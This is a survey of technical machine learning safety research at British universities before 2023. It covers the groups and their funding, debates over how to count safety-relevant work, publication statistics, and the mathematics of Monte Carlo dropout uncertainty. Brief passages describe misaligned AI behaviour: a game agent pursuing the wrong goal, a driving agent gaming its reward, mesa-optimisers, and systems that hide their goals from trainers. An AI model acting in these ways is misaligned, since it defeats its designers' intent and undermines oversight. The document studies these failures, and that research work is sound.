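# Technical machine learning safety research at British universities before 2023

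## The university groups and the problems they studied

Technical machine learning safety research studies how to make learned systems behave as their designers intend, including in conditions that nobody foresaw. From about the mid-2010s, groups in computing and engineering departments worked on it at Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London, University College London (UCL), Edinburgh and a few other British universities. Few began as safety groups. They came from statistics, computer vision, logic, security and robotics, and they continued to use the approaches of those fields.

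### Neural networks, and what snow does to them

Suppose a company trains a driving system in a place where it never snows, and one morning it snows.

The part of the system that processes images of the road is a neural network, a mathematical function made of many layers. A camera image enters as a grid of numbers, each between 0 and 255. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. Later layers repeat this process on the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer produces a score for each label, such as "car", "cyclist" or "empty road". The label with the highest score is the network's prediction.

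Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. A program runs the network on an example with a known right answer, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over many examples. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes training as using labelled examples to build an approximation *f̂* of an ideal function *f*, which labels every image as a person would. Away from those examples, engineers can only expect, from past experience, that *f̂* will stay close to *f*. They can't confirm this by reading the weights, since even a small network for recognising handwritten digits has over 60,000 of them.

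The same paper points to a difficulty that recurs throughout the field: an image classifier has no formal specification in the usual sense. A programmer can state exactly what a sorting routine must do, but can ask only that a classifier label images as a person would.

Snow is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use. The network still gives every label a score, and the score for "empty road" may be high even though snow covers the lane markings and the cyclist is half hidden.

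A self-driving car must also decide what to do, and designers may use reinforcement learning to train it. In this method, a program (the agent) tries actions and receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. A driving agent might gain points for progress along the route and lose them for collisions. Snow causes problems here too, because braking habits that earned high reward on dry tarmac now make the car slide. A separate problem is that the reward may poorly represent what the designers want. If they reward distance covered, the agent may learn to drive laps of an empty car park.

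A language model is a neural network that takes text as input. Its basic training task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program can write sentences and then pages by repeating this prediction. The model can fail when a question is unlike anything in its training text, and a common symptom is a fluent but wrong answer.

British researchers worked on different parts of this problem. Those studying uncertainty tried to measure how unsure the network was of each answer, so that the car could slow down or hand over to a person. Those studying robustness looked for disturbances that change the network's answer, including ones designed by an attacker. Huang and colleagues print photographs of cars that a highly trained network labels as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane or a horse after small alterations. They find it more worrying that resizing, cropping or a change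 of lighting can have the same effect, since those happen without any attacker. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no image in a specified set will change the answer. Interpretability research examines what in the picture the network relied on. Safe autonomy covers the whole vehicle, including its brakes. The car park example belongs to alignment, which means making a system pursue the goal its designers intend.

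### The groups

The main groups, as they stood around 2021 and 2022, were these.

| University | Group | Leading figures | Line of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Computational and Biological Learning Lab | Zoubin Ghahramani, Carl Rasmussen, Richard Turner, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, Adrian Weller, David Krueger | Probabilistic machine learning and uncertainty; alignment in Krueger's group |
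| Cambridge | Security researchers in the Computer Laboratory, with colleagues | Ross Anderson, Robert Mullins, Ilia Shumailov, Yiren Zhao | Attacks on learned models |
| Oxford | Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML) | Yarin Gal | Uncertainty in deep learning |
| Oxford | Torr Vision Group | Philip Torr | Computer vision; robustness |
| Oxford | Visual Geometry Group | Andrea Vedaldi | Computer vision; explaining image classifiers |
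| Oxford | Kwiatkowska's verification group | Marta Kwiatkowska | Proofs about probabilistic systems and neural networks |
| Oxford | Oxford Control and Verification (OXCAV) | Alessandro Abate | Verification and control; reinforcement learning |
| Imperial | Verification of Autonomous Systems Lab | Alessio Lomuscio | Proofs about neural networks and robot swarms |
| Imperial | Computational Logic and Argumentation | Francesca Toni | Explainable AI |
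| UCL | Centre for Artificial Intelligence | Tim Rocktäschel, among others | Machine learning, vision, language, reinforcement learning |
| Edinburgh | Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation | Ivan Titov | Language processing; interpretability |
| Edinburgh | Institute of Perception, Action and Behaviour | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Safe robot learning |

Safety was one interest among many at the Cambridge lab. The University of Cambridge's *Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory* describes the lab's purpose as understanding the brain and building artificial learning systems, and lists topics from machine hearing to bioinformatics. The lab mattered for safety because of its long practice in Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities. According to OATML's *Yarin Gal*, Gal took his doctorate there under Ghahramani before he moved to Oxford, so the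 best-known British group on uncertainty is partly an offshoot of Cambridge. Krueger, who joined the lab near the end of the period, is the exception in the table because he names reducing extinction risk from out-of-control AI as an aim of his research.

Anderson had spent his career on security engineering, and his group treated neural networks like any other software that people would try to break. In *Sponge Examples*, for instance, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that increase a network's energy use and response time.

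The verification groups have the longest history. Kwiatkowska has held her Oxford chair since 2007, according to Academia Europaea's *Marta Z. Kwiatkowska*. She led the development of PRISM, a program that checks whether a system with random elements satisfies a stated property. Engineers had used such checks on communication protocols and power management well before she applied the approach to machine learning. Lomuscio took a doctorate in formal logic in 1999, worked on software that checks systems of many interacting agents, and says he began working on machine learning models in 2015. Abate came from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. By the end of the period, his group, OXCAV, was also working on the problem of badly specified goals. In December 2022 it won a best-paper award at a workshop on machine learning safety for a method that discourages a reinforcement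 learning agent from causing side effects.

UCL researched a wide range of machine learning topics, but no group in its AI centre had safety in its name. *London*, an entry by the European network of AI laboratories ELLIS, divides the centre into machine reading, computer vision, and computational statistics and machine learning. The centre's reinforcement learning group, UCL DARK Lab, studies agents in open-ended environments that lack reliable reward functions. This is close to an alignment problem, although the group frames it as one of exploration and learning.

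Titov was a Reader (the rank below professor) at Edinburgh from 2017 to 2022 and then a full professor, according to his *Bio*. Ramamoorthy had been there since 2007. By November 2021 he was giving a lecture titled *Towards Safe AI for Learning-enabled Robots*, with surgery as his main example.

York, Liverpool and Manchester were notable for their work on autonomous systems. York ran the largest single programme of this kind. According to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, it spent £12 million between 2018 and 2023, partly on 26 demonstration projects around the world.

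### How a group was staffed and paid for

A British research group usually has one or a few permanent academics paid by the university, and almost everyone else is on temporary funding. Around the end of 2021, the University of Oxford listed 31 people in OATML, including associate members. Of these, 24 were doctoral students, one was a postdoc (a researcher on a fixed-term contract after the doctorate) and one was a senior research fellow. People also left quickly. OATML's *Group Members* lists one earlier postdoc who came in 2018 and left in 2019, and another who stayed until 2020, while doctoral students who arrived in 2017 finished in 2022. In such a group, students do most of the experiments, and a long-running project has to continue after the person who wrote the code leaves.

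Most groups had more than one source of funding. Research councils are public bodies that fund science through competitive proposals, and the main one for computing is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). An academic proposes a project, other academics review it, and a successful grant pays for staff and equipment for a set number of years. Huang and colleagues credit an EPSRC grant on "Mobile Autonomy" for their work on verifying image classifiers, which may be one reason self-driving cars are the paper's leading example. The European Research Council (ERC) ran a similar competition with larger awards for individuals. Kwiatkowska held two of its Advanced Grants, the second on deep learning, according to the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska*. Toni won another, which Imperial College London puts at €2.5 million, to run from October 2021 to September 2026.

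Some doctoral students entered the field through centres for doctoral training, publicly funded programmes that admit a cohort each year, teach the students together at first and then place them with supervisors. The centre closest to the subject was the one in Safe and Trusted AI, shared between King's College London and Imperial. King's College London's page *Professor Alessio Lomuscio* lists Lomuscio as its deputy director. Oxford had a centre in autonomous intelligent machines and another in cyber security, and both paid for students in OATML. Scholarships also funded students in the group. The University of Oxford counted five Rhodes Scholars, three Clarendon Scholars, three DeepMind Scholars and one student funded by Cancer Research UK.

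Fellowships and named chairs pay for a senior academic's time, which frees them from some of their teaching. Lomuscio held such a chair from 2018. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Chair in Emerging Technologies 2018* described his aim as "making safe and trustworthy AI a reality". Gal became a Turing AI Fellow in October 2019. The Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science), the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and the national research funding agency ran the fellowship scheme together, and Torr received its senior award in 2021.

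Companies also provided funding. Ghahramani's list of funders at the University of Cambridge includes Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon, as well as EPSRC and DARPA, the American defence research agency. Google gave him $750,000 in 2013 for a project to automate statistical analysis. According to Imperial College London's *Projects*, the bank JP Morgan shared the cost of a five-year chair for Toni from October 2020. Torr's chair was at one time named after Five AI, a British autonomous driving start-up where Ramamoorthy was a vice president from 2017 to 2020 while he held his Edinburgh post.

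These funding channels each support a named person or project for a fixed period. They suit a professor with a good idea and a few students, but they don't usually pay for a permanent team of engineers like the ones that built the leading companies' largest models.

### Where the universities end

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, is a company, so its papers are little evidence of what a university could do. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) were inside universities, but their founders set them up to study threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and much of their money came from philanthropists. A fair test has to count them separately from ordinary computing departments, because they are little evidence of whether those departments would take up the same questions.

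Researchers and papers often belong to more than one institution. Ghahramani led a Cambridge group of about 30 researchers while he was chief scientist at Uber. A 2024 copy of Tim Rocktäschel's *Short Bio* lists him as both leading a team at Google DeepMind and holding a chair at UCL, after an earlier job at Meta. Jointly written papers are even harder to place. *Sponge Examples* has five authors from Cambridge and one from Toronto, so it is best counted as Cambridge work. A DeepMind paper with one Oxford student among twenty authors would count as DeepMind work. Papers between these cases are best classed by who led the work and where they did it, though some belong to both a university and a company.

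How much of this work is relevant to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) depends on whether one judges by the researchers' aims, the models they studied or the people who later used the results.

The end of 2022 makes sense as a stopping point because conditions changed quickly afterwards. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months ministers were concerned with language models. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on these models with an initial £100 million, and by the end of the year it had become the AI Safety Institute. Academics who had worked on driving, medical images or robots now had a public body nearby with money and a direct interest in frontier models. Gal became the institute's director of research, according to UCSP's *Yarin Gal*. The Torr Vision Group began in 2005 as a computer vision group at Oxford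 Brookes University and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013. It now lists AI safety first among its applications, meaning the safety of language models and the agents built on them.

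## What makes safety research relevant to frontier AI

Safety research can be relevant to frontier models in three ways. It is relevant by aim if its authors meant it to help with such models, including more capable future ones. It is relevant by object if its authors studied such models, for example by running experiments on one. It is relevant by use if people who build or evaluate frontier models used it, whatever its authors intended.

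Readers can usually find a paper's aim in its introduction and what it studies in its experiments. Finding out whether anyone uses its method takes longer, because someone has to trace the method into a company's training code or an evaluator's tests, and companies keep much of that private. Whether a method is in use can also change years after publication.

### Three hard cases

Huang and colleagues worked towards proofs that no small disturbance to an image will change the label chosen by a network, such as one that reads handwritten digits. A proof about a small digit network is irrelevant to frontier models by aim and by object. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, roughly three million times as many as such a network. The proof would be relevant by use only if a developer applied its method, or a descendant of it, at something like that scale. Relevance by object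 also depends on the date. In 2016 the best image classifiers were among the most impressive learned systems anywhere, so a proof about one of them would have been harder to classify then than it seems now.

An alignment paper can address the risks of capable AI systems while studying a much simpler one. David Krueger's group at Cambridge worked on an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent kept running to the end of the level. The group wanted to show how a capable system might competently pursue the wrong goal, but the agent was a small network playing a cartoon game. A laboratory could still adopt the idea and test its own models for the same failure without using the game or the code. It seems fair to count that as use of the research if the laboratory's tests changed as a result, but not to count a passing citation.

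In the last case, the answer changed over time. Researchers had long used entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, to estimate how unsure an image classifier was. OATML at Oxford later adapted it to language models as semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers to a question and measuring how much their meanings differ. Judged by the object of study, the later paper is relevant to frontier AI but the older work on classifiers is not. The adaptation still doesn't strictly count as use, because academics made it. It would count if a company built the measure into a product or an evaluator built it into a test.

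| Work | By aim | By object | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a small digit classifier | No | No | Only if developers apply the method to far larger models |
| Wrong goal learned in a video game | Yes | No | Yes, if adopting the idea counts |
| Uncertainty measure for image classifiers, later adapted to language models | No | No for the early work, yes for the later paper | Only if developers or evaluators adopt it |

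Judging research by its aim alone favours Krueger's group and the existential-risk centres, and leaves out nearly all of the verification work. Judging it by what it studies leaves out most of the verification work and most of the work by Krueger's group and the centres. How research is used matters most for safety in practice, but is also the hardest to check.

A paper's stated aims can also be misleading. In 2021 Michael Cohen of FHI and two colleagues published a paper on an agent that learns by imitating a teacher. The accompanying forum post explains that the work is about mesa-optimisers, trained systems that come to pursue goals of their own. The paper never uses the word "mesa", perhaps because the authors expected academic reviewers to dislike it.

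### Leech's argument that adjacent work adds up

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020) makes the fullest case for counting work that isn't aimed at AI safety. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, was writing for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many of them had chosen AI safety partly because so few people seemed to work on it. He quotes a 2017 estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked in the field. He also quotes Seb Farquhar's 2018 estimate of $9.09 million in spending, which left out anyone working on verification, control, auditing or transparency for other reasons, and therefore a good part of what the British groups did.

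Leech uses "EA safety" to mean work by independent researchers and at FHI, DeepMind, OpenAI's safety teams, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a Californian non-profit) and similar places. Perhaps a third of this work happens at universities, and he counts that third as EA to avoid inflating academia's share. His "academia" therefore excludes FHI and DeepMind, so his question is similar to the one about British computing departments.

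Leech starts from the premise that effective altruist (EA) safety research is small, even compared with a single academic subfield. Larks, a pseudonymous author of yearly reviews of the field, covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and 37 of them worked full-time on safety as far as Leech knew.

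He also argues that research on capabilities (making systems better at their tasks) overlaps with research on short-term safety (making today's systems behave as intended). His main example is robustness, since a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and bad at its task.

His argument depends mostly on the premise that short-term safety overlaps with long-term safety, which he defines as anything that helps humans control AI at least as capable as people. The weak form of this premise is that at least some work on current systems will transfer directly to that problem. The very weak form is that some of it will probably help somehow, perhaps by building up the field or persuading sceptics that the problem is real. His best example is transparency, meaning direct human access to what a model has learned, which was a core mechanism in 6 of 11 alignment proposals that the researcher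 Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

Leech concludes from these premises that AI safety was less neglected than the quoted figures suggest. He adds that, if trends continued, academia would do more safety work over time and might eventually far exceed the EA contribution. He does not think this makes the subject a lower priority, because even the larger field was tiny compared with the investment in capabilities.

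To put a size on the academic part, he gives a formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

SR is the safety-relevant share of academic AI research. C and S are the shares of that research devoted to capabilities and to short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. Short-term safety research counts towards SR if it overlaps with long-term safety, but capabilities research must overlap with short-term safety as well.

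Leech multiplies SR by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he estimates at roughly 84,000 to 103,000. He then applies an 80% discount, so a unit of adjacent academic work counts a fifth as much as a unit of work aimed directly at long-term safety. He set the discount that high for the sake of argument and warns readers not to trust the resulting averages.

As an illustration, with values that are not Leech's, let C be 0.8, S be 0.02, and CS and SL both be 0.1. The capabilities term is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008, and the safety term is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, for a total of 0.01, or 1%. That is 900 of the 90,000 academics, which the discount reduces to the equivalent of 180 dedicated researchers, compared with about 110 in Larks's review.

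SL multiplies both terms, so the result rises and falls in proportion to it:

| SL | Relevant share | People, out of 90,000 | Equivalent after the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 90 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 450 | 90 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 900 | 180 |
| 0.30 | 3% | 2,700 | 540 |

The academic side matches the 110 when SL is about 0.06. Nobody has measured SL, and it is hard to see how anyone could before knowing what long-term safety requires. Leech accepts that the relevance of academic work would be near zero if short-term and long-term problems were separate classes.

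The example also depends heavily on CS. Four-fifths of the total comes from capabilities researchers, most of whom would not say they work on safety. Setting CS to zero reduces the total from 900 people to 180, and the discounted figure to 36. Scaling the model down would not give a valid British number either, because it treats every academic institution as equally suited to safety work, which Leech says is untrue.

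As a check, Leech looked for mainstream academic work that had proved useful to alignment. His examples include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks against it. Two others on his list have British roots. Empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, came from the University of Hertfordshire in 2005, and the work on the game theory of software agents is by Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. Leech also points to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment and so would score nothing if judged by its stated aim.

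### Shlegeris's objection and Leech's replies

Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded the safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on Leech's post. He gave about 30% weight to Leech being roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought it more likely that the discount should be heavier, because alignment probably needs "really focused attention" and people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems.

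Shlegeris suggested estimating the total value of each side directly. He guessed that EA safety had produced something like 70% of the value. On the illustrative numbers above, if 110 dedicated researchers produced that 70%, the other 30% equals the output of about 47 more. If 900 academics produced that 30%, each produced about a twentieth as much value as a dedicated researcher, a discount of roughly 95%.

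He also used Leech's list of examples against him, saying that two pieces of EA work from 2019 alone seemed more significant than the nine or so academic contributions Leech had named from two decades. The two were the analysis of mesa-optimisers and Eric Drexler's proposal to think of advanced AI as a collection of specialised services. Drexler's proposal did come from Oxford, but from FHI, an existential-risk centre.

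Leech agreed that weighting by value was clearly better, and said he had used headcounts because they were easier. He defended the list as things he had happened across, and argued that if someone with his shallow knowledge of AI could think of nine, there were probably many more. He also suggested that the two of them might disagree about how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment, since he had assumed medium to high transfer. He later wrote of the post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

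The objection is stronger for some problems than for others. Hardly anyone in an ordinary department in 2020 had a professional reason to study systems that hide their goals from their trainers, so that work was unlikely to appear by accident. In research on uncertainty, by contrast, a method that detects when a model is guessing works equally well whether its inventor was thinking about brain scans or superintelligence. Leech conceded that dividing the problem into classes this way would help, but he felt his model already had too many adjustable parts.

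Vojta Kovařík, another commenter, asked how much usefulness a researcher loses by working on the right topic without knowing why it matters. He thought the loss might be as little as 10%, but said that 98% wouldn't greatly surprise him either. He argued that if the loss is that large, changing why academics do their research would bring huge gains, and giving up on academia would be a mistake.

Using a headcount also means assuming that work in one part of the field can substitute for work in another, an assumption questioned in another comment on Leech's post. If safe AI requires both robustness and alignment, extra robustness research does not make up for a lack of alignment research. This concern applies especially to the British groups, which had many people working on robustness and verification but few on alignment.

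### Safety gains that are also capability gains

A separate worry is that work in the overlap Leech calls CS may mainly advance capabilities. One of his critics argued that almost all EA safety work advances safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream academic work is neutral or does the reverse. A robustness paper that makes classifiers more reliable may simply help companies deploy them sooner.

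Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, thought it helped that companies have a strong commercial reason to do some alignment work themselves. He imagined a cleaning robot with a hand-written reward for removing dust, which might throw out dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody would buy the robot until someone had found a better way to give it goals. Leech thought this incentive could also do harm if methods good enough for weak systems made it profitable to build stronger ones that those methods couldn't control.

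Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely language models' results on safety benchmarks track their general capability. They gave each of several dozen models a single capability score based on a set of general benchmarks (standard tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning), then measured how well that score correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. For many safety benchmarks the correlation was high, so a developer could announce progress on safety after doing little more than training a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and propose defining safety research by goals whose measures can vary independently of general capability.

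If a test rewards a model both for being right and for being suitably confident, a model that answers more questions correctly will score better, even if it is just as overconfident about the ones it still gets wrong. A test that only compares stated confidence with the actual rate of correct answers comes closer to isolating the safety property.

A safety benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is safer whatever the reason. But the correlation suggests that the improvement would have come without any safety researchers. The study covers benchmarks for language models, so it can't show which of the older British papers on image classifiers or robots were redundant in this way.

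### What the publication counts show

Counting papers avoids guessing at overlaps but still requires deciding what counts as a safety paper. The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety-related articles released between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. Annual output grew by 315% over that period.

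ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability, verification, alignment, unwanted bias and the training of users. The definition excludes papers that only improve accuracy, most work on privacy, and research agendas. ETO staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and used it to develop simple rules, such as keyword matches. A program then applied those rules to a much larger set of articles, and ETO trained its classifier on the results. One rule ETO mentions uses the year of publication, so some of the growth ETO later measured may come from the classifier itself.

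For the slightly later period of 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* lists 2,471 articles with at least one author at a British organisation. That is 4% of the world total and puts Britain fourth, just behind Germany and far behind the United States and China. Britain appears to do better among highly cited articles, where it ranks third with 313, or 6%. No British university is among the ten most productive organisations, but ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* places Oxford in the top ten for highly cited work in the 2018–2023 data.

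If the 4% share also held in 2017–2022, about 1,200 of the 30,000 articles had a British author. The departments' own output was smaller, because that figure includes papers from DeepMind and FHI, and papers on which one British academic joined a large foreign team. The figure could also be too low, because ETO counts articles with no affiliation data in its world total but may leave them out of the national figures.

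The field is much smaller by a count from July 2026. Its compilers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. They sorted each paper into one of four classes: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Only the first class counts as safety. It contains 9 papers for 2019, 26 for 2020, 31 for 2021 and 48 for 2022, a total of 114 out of about 16,000 accepted papers, or 0.7%. By 2025 the yearly figure had risen to 744.

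Most of the gap between ETO's count of 30,000 and the conference count of 114 comes from the sources searched. ETO searched a vast collection of scholarly articles, while the conference count covers three highly selective venues and four of ETO's six years. As shares of the research examined, the counts are much closer, at 2% for ETO and 0.7% for the conferences. The rest of the gap comes from different definitions of safety research. ETO includes a proof about a digit classifier because verification is on its list, but the same proof would probably fall under reliability in the conference scheme. An attack on an image classifier could count in both, and adversarial robustness was the largest part of the conference count's safety class from 2020 to 2022.

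Some of the academic work on this disagreement over definitions is British. Fearnley and Habli of the University of York argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety", as applied to AI, has widened to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. They measure this widening against the term's use in safety science, the discipline concerned with keeping aircraft and power stations safe. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, the Georgetown researchers deliberately chose the wider usage, which some people in the AI safety field criticised and others praised.

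Narrow surveys can also miss work that their authors happen not to read. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* barely covers interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy. Shah calls these areas relevant to alignment and says he left them out mainly because he had not been following them. They are roughly the areas where British departments did their best work, so the absence of these areas from such reviews is weak evidence that the work didn't matter.

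The 2021 edition of the yearly review that Leech used for his headcount has the same limitation. Of the 23 research organisations with their own headings, three are British university groups: FHI, CSER and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which works on philosophy and economics. None is a computing department, although a group from Berkeley's computing department has a heading. But the review files papers by organisation, which hides some departmental work. For example, Lewis Hammond's paper on games drawn as causal diagrams, which might help to show when an agent has an incentive to deceive, appears under FHI. Two of its co-authors, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge, were from Oxford's computer science department.

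## Estimating when a neural network is uncertain

A network that labels a snow-covered road "empty road" with an output of 99% appears nearly certain. The 99% comes from softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If there are two labels with raw scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 0.88, and if the scores are 6 and 0, it gets 0.998.

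Such numbers are calibrated if they match how often the network is right, so that about 900 of every 1,000 labels given at 90% are correct. Softmax does not ensure this. Training pushes the outputs towards sensible values only on images like those in the training set, and the gap between two raw scores often keeps growing as the input moves away from familiar data. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a case in which an input far outside the training data gets an output of 1, although other functions that fit the same data would give it different outputs.

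Their remedy began the line of work that Gal took from Cambridge to Oxford.

### Averaging over many possible networks

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights. Many other sets would fit the training images about equally well, and they might disagree about snow. A Bayesian neural network takes all of them into account. It starts with a prior, p(W), which is a probability distribution over the weights W before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are known:

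p(W | data) = p(data | W) × p(W) / p(data)

The prediction is the average of every possible network's output, weighted by the posterior. If the plausible networks disagree, the average spreads probability over several labels.

The term p(data) is hard to compute because it requires a total over every possible setting of the weights. Kendall and Gal (2017) explain in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that no formula gives this total for a neural network. Checking every setting is also infeasible. If each of the 60,000 weights in a small digit classifier could take only two values, the number of combinations would have more than 18,000 digits.

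Researchers had known this since the early 1990s, when David MacKay and Radford Neal developed Bayesian neural networks, and had proposed various ways to approximate these networks. According to Gal and Ghahramani, recent approximations doubled the number of parameters and took longer to train. Few engineers would accept the extra parameters and training time for a network that was no more accurate.

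### Dropout as approximate inference

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. For each training example, the program sets a random selection of units to zero, perhaps one in five, and adjusts the weights using the remaining units. This keeps each unit from depending on any particular other unit. Engineers normally switch dropout off when they use the trained network, and scale the weights to compensate.

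Gal and Ghahramani showed that this procedure is already a form of variational inference, which approximates the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Their family, q(W), consists of a fixed set of weights with random columns deleted. Deleting a column removes one unit's input to the next layer, so each pattern of deletions gives a slightly different network.

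The search minimises this quantity:

−∫ q(W) log p(data | W) dW + KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

The first part is large if the networks drawn from q fit the data badly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani estimate the integral by drawing one random network for each training example. The first part then becomes the usual training error under dropout. The second becomes, approximately, a penalty on large weights of the kind engineers commonly add anyway. Anyone who had trained a network in the standard way with dropout had been doing approximate Bayesian inference without intending to. (Formally, the match is with an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts probabilities on whole functions.)

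To use the result, one leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network T times, with new random deletions each time. If ŷₜ is the output of pass t, the prediction and its variance are:

mean = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

variance = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − mean² + 1/τ

The term 1/τ stands for noise in the data. Suppose three passes give a car's distance as 18, 20 and 22 metres. The mean is 20, and the spread between passes adds 2.7 to the variance. If they give 5, 20 and 35 metres, the mean is still 20, but the spread adds 150. The technique became known as Monte Carlo (MC) dropout.

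Estimating uncertainty with dropout was attractive because it worked on networks people already had. Gal and Ghahramani trained a network on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had it predict values well beyond the end of the record. The network confidently predicted a senseless value with dropout off, and its prediction was still poor with dropout on, but the variance was large. In another test, they gradually rotated a handwritten 1, and the network's label changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the images it classified as 5, the softmax outputs varied widely across 100 passes.

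They also compared dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten standard regression datasets. On all ten, dropout had the best predictive log-likelihood, a score that rewards both accuracy and suitable uncertainty. On Boston house prices, for example, it scored −2.46 against −2.57 and −2.90. But most of the networks had only 50 hidden units, so the results are weak evidence about large ones.

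### Ignorance and noise

A neural network's prediction can be uncertain because the network was trained on too little relevant data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the input is too noisy to settle the question (aleatoric uncertainty). A cyclist in a snowstorm may cause epistemic uncertainty in a self-driving car trained only in sunshine. A badly overexposed photograph causes aleatoric uncertainty, however many such photographs the network was trained on. In practice, only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more data, because it shrinks as relevant data accumulate.

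For a classifier, one can separate the two by comparing the passes. Entropy has the formula H = −Σ p log p, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, give the standard decomposition:

mutual information = H(average of the passes) − average of H(each pass)

The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the expected aleatoric uncertainty. Their difference is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which weights were right. The following example has two labels and two passes.

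| Probability of "cyclist" in each pass | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The final prediction is 50% in both rows. In the first, the versions of the network make fairly confident but conflicting predictions, so the uncertainty is largely epistemic. In the second, every version predicts close to 50%, which suggests that the image is ambiguous.

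For regression, Kendall and Gal trained the network to output a noise variance, σ², with each prediction, without needing labels for the variance. The training loss for each pixel is (error)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ², so a larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. For an error of 2, the loss is 2 at a variance of 1, about 1.19 at a variance of 4 and about 2.32 at a variance of 100.

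They then trained networks to estimate depth from single outdoor photographs, using a quarter, half or all of the training photographs in the Make3D dataset, and tested them on its held-out photographs. They also tested two of the networks on indoor scenes.

| Training data | Test scenes | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
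| All | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter | Indoor | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All | Indoor | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Epistemic variance falls as training data increase and rises on unfamiliar scenes, while aleatoric variance barely changes. Kendall and Gal conclude that safety-critical systems need epistemic variance to detect situations unlike those in their training data. However, the fully trained network has a lower variance on unfamiliar indoor scenes (4.87) than the quarter-trained network has on familiar ones (7.73), so no single threshold would work for both networks. The separation was less clear in a second experiment, on labelling street scenes, where the aleatoric measure more than doubled on indoor images, from 0.111 to 0.264, even though it was not supposed to respond to unfamiliarity.

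Estimating uncertainty with dropout was also slow. One of their networks processed an image in 150 milliseconds, but 50 dropout passes often made the process 50 times slower. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 100 metres in the 7.5 seconds needed to produce an uncertainty estimate for one image.

### Prior networks

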